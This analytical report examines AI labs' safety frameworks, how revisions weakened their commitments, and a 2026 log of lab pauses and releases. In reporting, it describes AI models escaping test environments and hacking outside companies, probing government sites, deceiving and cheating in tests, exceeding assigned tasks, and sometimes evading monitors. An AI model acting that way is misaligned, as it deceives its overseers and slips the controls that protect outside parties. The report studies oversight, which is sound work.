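The ranking depends partly on the method. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also considers what companies do. Its July 2025 edition gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The order at the top is the same, but Meta drops well below Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their narrow focus on written commitments, which Meta had made more explicit. An observer can be fairly confident that Anthropic and OpenAI had documented more than the others, but not that either would show more restraint.

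### How often revisions weaken a promise

A grade describes a framework on one date, but labs keep rewriting their frameworks. Zhu collected every version that twelve developers had published and that could still be retrieved, along with each developer's own account of its changes. The account could be a list of changes, an announcement or a redline (a copy with every edit marked).

Zhu examined twelve revisions by seven companies, matching each old commitment with its counterpart in the new version and looking for additions, which produced 710 entries. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the lab would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not.

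Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Most of the rest strengthened one. Labs also added 173 commitments. Zhu's counts imply that when a lab revised its framework, it weakened, removed or moved about 43% of the existing commitments, strengthened 14% and left 43% unchanged. These proportions probably overstate the risk in a typical revision, because they leave out most of Anthropic's minor revisions. One of those made only five material changes to a framework with 61 commitments.

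Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the lab's account would learn about each change. A change was announced if the account made clear which commitment had changed and in which direction, even if it described a whole group of commitments at once. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment or its group but did not explain how it had changed. If the account did not identify the change at all, it was silent. There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

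strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, including additions, of which 118 were silent and 134 were only partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64% (252/392). The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30% (118/392).

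Google DeepMind revised a danger threshold that directly affects crunch time. It had set the threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024. In the next version, it dropped the number and the dates and compared progress with "historical rates" instead. When it announced the new version, it said only that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

On the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the lab left it out entirely, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The strict reading also counts changes that the lab mentioned without making clear whether the promise had become weaker or stronger. On that reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, because labs were more likely to mention a weakening without making clear that it was one.

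| Revision | Existing commitments | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 48% | 11% |
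| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions combined | 175 | 43 | 23 | No account | No account |

Anthropic and OpenAI weakened the most commitments in a single revision, but they also had the highest grades from Stelling and colleagues. A lab that makes many definite promises has more promises it can weaken, so simply counting weakened promises would make labs that had promised little look better. xAI has no silent revision rate because it never explained its changes, which is worse for readers than even the highest rate in the table.

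The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, coded the changes first, and other Claude runs checked its work. Zhu wrote the rules and settled disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. During these checks, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by section of the framework instead of by commitment gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is more secure, because the coders agreed much better on the direction of changes.

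Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. In her work on Challenger, Vaughan used "structural secrecy" to describe how specialists in a large organization each see only their own part. People who write a list of changes may similarly describe the themes they had in mind and miss individual commitments. That would explain gaps in general, but not why they describe strengthened commitments more clearly than others. Zhu thinks this difference better fits an older theory that organizations show outsiders a structure that differs from what they do. Another possible explanation is that staff enjoy announcing new safeguards.

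An auditor who has only the latest framework will mistake every unannounced change for the original standard. The auditor should keep a copy of each version, because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its label. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of which materially changed a commitment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The policy grouped these measures into levels. Level 3, for example, covered models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

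Anthropic first softened the promise in October 2024. If it could not put the Level 3 measures in place immediately, it would now "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime, and senior executives could approve faster or simpler measures that were equally protective. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Other parts of the policy still provided for a pause, including during the training of a model that needed Level 3 security.

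On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied Level 3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

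Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, has said that people at the company were confused about which insiders the standard was supposed to cover. He thinks it was unrealistic to aim to stop sophisticated employees with authorized access in the time available. He may be right, but that doesn't answer the objection about timing. An auditor should record that Anthropic revised this promise only eight days before it applied, and that it did so publicly, by publishing a redline.

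Anthropic's record from the same month also contains evidence in its favour. The company applied Level 3 although it was not sure the model had crossed the danger threshold, and it built filters to block dangerous biological and chemical content. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. The written promise affected what people at Anthropic did, even though the company had relaxed part of it.

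Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change. Anthropic stopped promising to pause on its own if it could not keep the risk acceptable. It divided the policy into measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry. Protection against theft by hostile states, for example, became a recommendation.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had often failed to establish whether a model was dangerous, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without their help. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if a careful lab paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace.

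Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it added new duties. It now publishes a list of safety goals with target dates and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some used only internally.

The revision also changed the promise closest to crunch time, which concerns automated AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, compares the old and new thresholds. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a later one, at which two years of AI progress would take one year.

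### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky's first defence is that the policy's text had always reserved Anthropic's right to revise it and contained an escape clause in case rivals did not adopt similar measures. He regarded the original as a first attempt at a new kind of document and thought it would probably need large changes. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

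Karnofsky also argues that the old rules distorted judgement. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the next capability thresholds, its policy would have required a slowdown that might last years, with little benefit if rivals carried on. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that models were still below the threshold. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years, and he wanted to change the policy well before then.

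This is a good argument against a rule that penalizes honest measurement. It is also evidence from inside a lab that what the lab would lose by holding back can affect how people interpret a safety test. A forecaster should remember this when a lab reports that a model has fallen just short of a threshold, whichever version of the policy the lab follows.

Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had told outsiders to rely on the promise. One said employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. Others had chosen jobs believing that it would. The critics argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if its rivals did the same, it could have written that. The blogger thezvi also wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises many people had relied on. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who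 had promised what to whom.

The two sides disagree partly about what the promise was. Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revision, but that does not cancel the assurances employees gave in person. An auditor should record the written promise as revised before it applied, and record the spoken assurances separately. The evidence suggests that the spoken promise was broken, but it rests on the recollections of the people who heard it. This is a reason to give less weight to similar assurances in future from any lab that can rewrite its own policy.

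Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued the new reports, especially those on models in internal use. But they expect Anthropic to be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will damage its reputation less. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for those goals.

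### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original escape clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any rival about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before version 3.0, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were less careful. It now starts with weaker future safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

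Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has an extremely capable model, no rival is close to building one, and it cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the leading labs are as close together in crunch time as Cotra expects, the promise may not apply then.

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It included the clause in its list of changes, but did not mention there that it had dropped a firm promise to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing.

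When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind can now consider how much risk the model adds compared with rivals' models. In the version Stelling and colleagues graded, Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

These clauses address a real problem, but they also make each lab's standards depend on its rivals'. If one lab weakens its safeguards, a second can use that as a reason to relax its own, and a third can then point to both. A forecaster who treats the labs' decisions as independent will therefore underestimate the chance that they all weaken their safeguards together. Before relying on a promise, an observer should check whether it would still apply if the least careful rival had already released a similar model.

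### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years. This pledge is the closest precedent for judging whether a lab will move a large share of its resources to safety in crunch time.

Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

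The pledge looks broken, although the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept the pledge, and the wording was loose. Twenty per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would be a much smaller share of what it bought later, and the company could have postponed using most of the promised computing power until the final year. A pledge of a share of each year's computing power would have left less room for argument.

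The pledge is useful evidence because keeping it required giving the team scarce computing power that the people building OpenAI's products also wanted. By most accounts, the team lost out. A forecaster estimating whether OpenAI will redirect AI labour to safety should give this episode more weight than the company's 83% score on its White House commitments.

### What a revision reveals

All seven companies in Zhu's comparison weakened at least some of their commitments, so knowing that a lab has done this barely helps to predict how it will behave. For example, if 95% of the labs that will later show restraint have weakened a promise, and 100% of the labs that will not have also done so, the likelihood ratio is 0.95. That lowers a 20% estimate of restraint to about 19%.

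The timing of a change probably distinguishes labs better. If 20% of the labs that will hold back, and 50% of those that will not, had relaxed a rule within weeks of having to follow it, the ratio would be 0.4. Learning that a lab had done this would lower the same 20% estimate that it will hold back to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has yet followed enough labs to measure the real ones. But last-minute changes deserve particular attention because by then the lab knows what the old rule would require it to give up.

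A lab that drops a promise shows that it wants the freedom to act otherwise, but not that it has decided to use that freedom. Dropping the promise also reduces the damage to its reputation if it does. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up. This pause was narrower than the one Anthropic had originally promised, which covered training as well as release, but it shows that dropping the promise in version 3.0 did not mean Anthropic would never hold back a model.

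## What AI labs did when safety cost them something

An observer needs a record of each lab's decisions as well as its promises, because a lab can hold back without having promised to, as Anthropic did in November 2026, or rush a launch without breaking any written rule.

A decision log has one row for each time a lab stood to lose something by being cautious. Its columns give the date, the pressure on the lab, the cautious option, what the lab did, what it lost as a result, and what happened next. Every lab gets the same columns, so the observer has to look for restraint by labs with a bad reputation and lapses by labs with a good one.

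### Launches before 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July without the safety report it had promised, and published one in August.

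TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished a version of its Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Amodei's claim about giving up revenue is general, and this is the kind of specific example that would support it.

| Lab and date | Pressure | Cautious option | What the lab did | Cost to the lab | What followed |
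|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer 2022 | Rivals building similar models | Hold back Claude | Held it back | The chance to be first in a huge market | ChatGPT took the lead |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | A launch date and a rival's event | Allow more time for tests | Tested in about a week | None | Staff complaints reached the press |
| Google, March 2025 | Rivals' new models | Publish the model card at launch | Published it three weeks later | None | British MPs accused Google of breaking a promise |
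| xAI, July 2025 | Rivals' new models | Publish a safety report at launch | Launched without one | None | xAI published a report in August |

The release of GPT-4o is the most informative of the three lapses because OpenAI shortened the tests themselves, whereas a lab that publishes a model card late may have run every test on time. None of these developers had reported that its model crossed a danger threshold the developer had set, so holding the model back would have meant acting on a vaguer worry than the one OpenAI faced in August 2026.

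### OpenAI's first pause

According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. A delay that officials request is weak evidence of what a lab would choose on its own, so it should not count as voluntary restraint.

OpenAI chose the next delay itself. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled environment during testing and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

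OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and then let this work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

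Meanwhile, OpenAI had been testing Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July incident. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

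Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that the delay could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. OpenAI's safety framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, but this requirement had been untested because no model had reached that level before.

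On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards now sufficiently minimized the risk. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

By its own account, OpenAI kept its promise. It had said that government agencies and outside safety organizations would test the model, but the company itself judged when the safeguards were sufficient.

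The evidence on Astra's safety was mixed. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

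OpenAI added monitoring and limited the new model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A stricter lab might have waited until the model was at least as easy to monitor as the old one. The limits also blocked some of customers' legitimate work on finding and fixing security flaws, as OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

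Under one of its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to stop an activity if its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch the engineers had to prove that the rocket would fail. The rule will be harder to follow when an alarm interrupts a run that the company badly needs to finish.

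### What the delay cost

OpenAI has described the setbacks only in general terms. In August it referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that a later pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can still roughly estimate the size of the August delay.

The lost time is hard to measure because OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra. The two-week training pause is a reasonable minimum. The maximum is about nine weeks, since the incident happened in July and the model came out on 3 September. OpenAI spent time in those weeks fixing its systems and testing the model, and it would have done some of that work anyway, so two to six weeks is a sensible estimate.

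The direct cost of unused computers was probably small for a company of this size. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips used for AI. If 100,000 of them had stood idle for two weeks, at an assumed $3 an hour each, the bill would have been:

100,000 × 336 hours × $3 ≈ $101 million

The real figure may be much lower, because OpenAI could use idle chips for other research or to serve customers.

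Monitoring may set research back more than a pause in the long run, because it continues after a pause would have ended. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If that activity takes up half of the lab's research computing, monitoring adds about 10% to the computing power the lab needs for research. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing roughly five weeks of research.

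Falling behind competitors is the more serious risk. Cotra expects the leading labs to be about a month apart when crunch time begins, so a lab that delays by two to six weeks could lose its lead. In this case, OpenAI does not seem to have fallen far behind. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that GPT-6 Astra came out in the same week as updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google, and attracted so much use that OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses fewer sales by launching a few weeks late.

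Some of the consequences for OpenAI will also appear later. The large run that it held until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so holding it may have delayed a model that outsiders had not yet heard of.

### A second pause and a shelved model

On 25 September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for a second time after another agent escaped its test environment. Kahn reported that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient (*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). In hindsight, OpenAI had restarted its large run before its controls were good enough. It considered the September incident less severe than the one in July.

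OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI would abandon the training run involved and start a new one. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running.

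Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown high levels of deception in tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so the company was giving up an improvement that customers would have noticed.

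The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI had planned to release the upgrade in October, so it went 17 to 47 days without the product it had intended to sell, depending on the planned date. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with a GPT-6.1 Sol, which indicates that OpenAI had gone ahead with the cheaper model of the shelved generation.

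GPT-6.2 Astra also brings OpenAI closer to crunch time. OpenAI rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI will therefore have more useful models for its own research when it next decides whether to hold back.

### Real restraint or a response to scrutiny

The argument that OpenAI's restraint was real starts with what it gave up. While rivals were releasing models, OpenAI delayed its most important product, paused its largest training run and then abandoned a finished model. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic said it did not need one. OpenAI could have used that statement to justify continuing.

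Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. She argued that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long or short the delay. By that definition, 27 days could be enough. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports a positive reading more strongly, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and no outside victim was demanding action. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, which makes a publicity stunt less likely.

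The other reading is that OpenAI had little choice. After the July incident, any company would have needed to repair its test systems, whether or not it cared about long-term risk. Incidents at several labs had led members of Congress to work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article published by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). OpenAI researchers had signed a petition for slower development, and the company was losing senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

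Some of the political pressure was against caution. Condon reported that President Trump, asked about AI in September, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But he did not threaten to punish a lab for pausing, while lawmakers were threatening new rules if the labs did not act.

Both readings are probably partly right. The August pause is weaker evidence because OpenAI was under scrutiny, which might have led even a lab with little interest in restraint to pause. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, though the company already had a strong model on sale and had to wait only a few weeks for a replacement.

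OpenAI released Astra after 27 days, and it allowed internal work that met its new security rules. Even if the pause was sincere, it was shorter than the 90 days required by the earlier forecasting question about holding back a model.

### Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms

Anthropic made its most expensive known decision of 2026 in February, when it refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of people in the United States. The department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

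Anthropic's defence contract had been worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's designation could cost the company more than that, because it gives other military suppliers a reason to avoid Claude. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. But an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

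The refusal also brought Anthropic some benefits. In the days after it, Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Anthropic could not have counted on these benefits to offset the lost government business, but an estimate of what it gave up should subtract them.

Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the military's classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for any use of force, and that OpenAI would provide its models only through the cloud, with its own technical safeguards. These stated limits resemble the ones Anthropic had wanted. Critics said the agreement still allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens.

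OpenAI gained a customer soon after a rival had lost one by refusing. It may have obtained similar protection by negotiating differently, or it may have accepted wording that protects much less. An outsider would need the full contract, and evidence of how the military uses the models, to know which. Without them, it would be unfair to log this simply as one lab refusing and another giving in.

The episode is strong evidence that Anthropic will keep to a limit on how its models are used when a powerful customer threatens to punish it. It is weaker evidence of how long the company would delay a model while rivals moved ahead. At about the same time, the same leaders who were willing to accept a large loss to keep that limit loosened another principle by narrowing the conditions under which Anthropic would pause development.

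### Anthropic's decision not to pause in August

Anthropic also dealt with safety incidents in the summer of 2026. Its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests because somebody had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. On 14 August, the company published a 186-page report concluding that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report.

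Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's announcement four days later and called it a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. A well-prepared lab may have less need to pause, so if Anthropic was right, carrying on was reasonable and should not be recorded in the log as a lapse.

But Anthropic made this judgement under the pressure Karnofsky had described, to reach a finding that avoids a costly slowdown. OpenAI faced the same pressure when it decided on 1 September that Astra was safe enough to release. Each company had more to lose from a delay than anyone else.

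Anthropic may also have done more in August than its statement suggests. 北京商报 reported that after reviewing the incidents, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. This would be a real sacrifice and a useful precedent for redirecting labour in crunch time, but the account rests on a single newspaper report and needs confirmation before a forecaster gives it much weight.

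In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and described its approach as "deliberately more conservative". Axios reported that it also called for a global pause in AI development that month. In August, however, Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own. These positions are compatible if it believed that pausing alone would do little good, which was also its reason for dropping its written promise to pause.

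### The endorsements of 12 September

Amodei moved the discussion from individual pauses to the speed of the whole industry. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued that without slower development, rogue AI agents might take over the internet, perhaps within six months. The leaders of three other labs endorsed it the same day, as described by Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*:

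| Leader | Lab | Response to the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | "Dario is right" |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Called its direction correct, with details still to work out |

Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Amodei also limited his proposal, writing that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead is a few months, he would support a pause of a few months at most.

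These leaders gave up very little by endorsing the essay. Berkowitz noted that publicly putting safety first might be the only way for the industry to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the statements would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

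Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing the sale could be expensive because it delays access to a large source of money, but it also spares the company pressure from public shareholders for a while. Weak demand for the shares or unfinished accounts could also have caused the delay, so it is evidence of restraint only if safety was the main reason.

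### What the labs did next

OpenAI paused training a second time 13 days after the endorsements, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra three days later. These decisions partly meet Sacks's challenge, because OpenAI acted without waiting for a law. But OpenAI made both decisions in response to problems it had found in its own systems, and neither shows that it would slow a model that had passed its tests merely because the field was moving too fast.

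On the day OpenAI shelved the model, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Such a rule would make labs justify going ahead at a fixed point, as the Navy's certification rules do for submarines. OpenAI said it was working towards full safety cases, so observers will have to check whether a run ever stops for lack of one.

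In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and Brockman wrote that labs should agree on thresholds for how far AI exceeds human abilities, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

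Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the plan leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Until someone fills those gaps, OpenAI gives up nothing by supporting the plan. Its main use to a forecaster is as a standard for judging OpenAI's later conduct.

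Anthropic took longer to act on its leader's words. Its work with outside evaluators and its pause in general releases both began in November. The pause goes further than anything Anthropic said in August was necessary. It is also closer than the Pentagon dispute to the choice labs will face in crunch time, because rivals can sell new models while Anthropic waits. The pause is too recent to show how long Anthropic will accept that disadvantage. Anthropic can also still use new models in its own research.

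For Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the entry after 12 September should stay blank until there is evidence of a specific decision. Hassabis and Musk may have slowed work without announcing it, or changed nothing.

| Lab and date | Pressure | Cautious option | What the lab did | Cost to the lab | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A powerful customer's demands | Refuse certain military uses | Refused | Defence business and a supply-chain label | Mixed court rulings and more downloads |
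| OpenAI, February 2026 | A valuable contract | Decline, or insist on strict limits | Signed, with stated limits | None known | Critics called the limits loose |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | Rivals, with a major model nearly ready | Stop until new controls are in place | Paused some training and delayed Astra | Perhaps two to six weeks, plus monitoring | Released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
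| Anthropic, August 2026 | Rivals, after its own test incidents | Pause its most capable models | Said no pause was required | Reported transfer of 150 engineers | Paused general release in November |
| OpenAI, 25 September 2026 | Rivals' new models | Stop training its latest models | Stopped | Reportedly one abandoned run | End date of the pause unknown |
| OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | A launch planned for October | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld it | 17 to 47 days without the upgrade | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
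| Anthropic, November 2026 | Rivals free to sell new models | Hold back new advanced models | Stopped general release | Not yet known | Too recent to judge |

### Decisions that stayed inside the labs

OpenAI has the most entries for 2026 partly because it published dates, reasons and admissions that other labs could have kept private. Such differences in disclosure can make a lab look better or worse than it is. Suppose two labs each face ten difficult decisions and hold back in three. If one publishes all ten and the other publishes only those three, the log would show restraint in 30% of the first lab's decisions and 100% of the second's, although they behaved identically.

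The missing decisions could also include acts of restraint. A lab may cancel a dangerous experiment without announcing it, because that would reveal its research plans to rivals. Or its executives may overrule a safety team and release a model that causes no visible harm. Outsiders would probably hear of neither unless an employee spoke up. Even OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was reported by a newspaper before the company confirmed it.

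The most important gap in the record for predicting behavior in crunch time is whether labs internally use the models they hold back from customers. OpenAI announced that customers would not get GPT-6.1 Astra, but that does not settle whether its own researchers can use the model. Whenever a lab holds back a model, an observer should ask for a separate record of internal use, which outside evaluators working inside the lab could provide.

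Ordinary releases belong in the record too, because the rate at which a lab held back depends on how often it went ahead. Between 3 September and 17 November, OpenAI released at least six models, counting GPT-6.1 Sol, and withheld one. Some of the six may have been safe enough that caution required no delay, so one in seven is not a meaningful rate of restraint. To calculate one, an observer would need to know which releases worried their testers.

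## Which signals deserve the most weight

A log of one lab's decisions may hold dozens of entries, and in most of them the lab will have given up very little by being careful. An observer who only counts the careful decisions will overrate a lab that has faced little pressure for a few years. The entries should be weighted, and a model with just two kinds of organization is enough to show roughly how unequal the weights should be.

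### Cheap and costly tests

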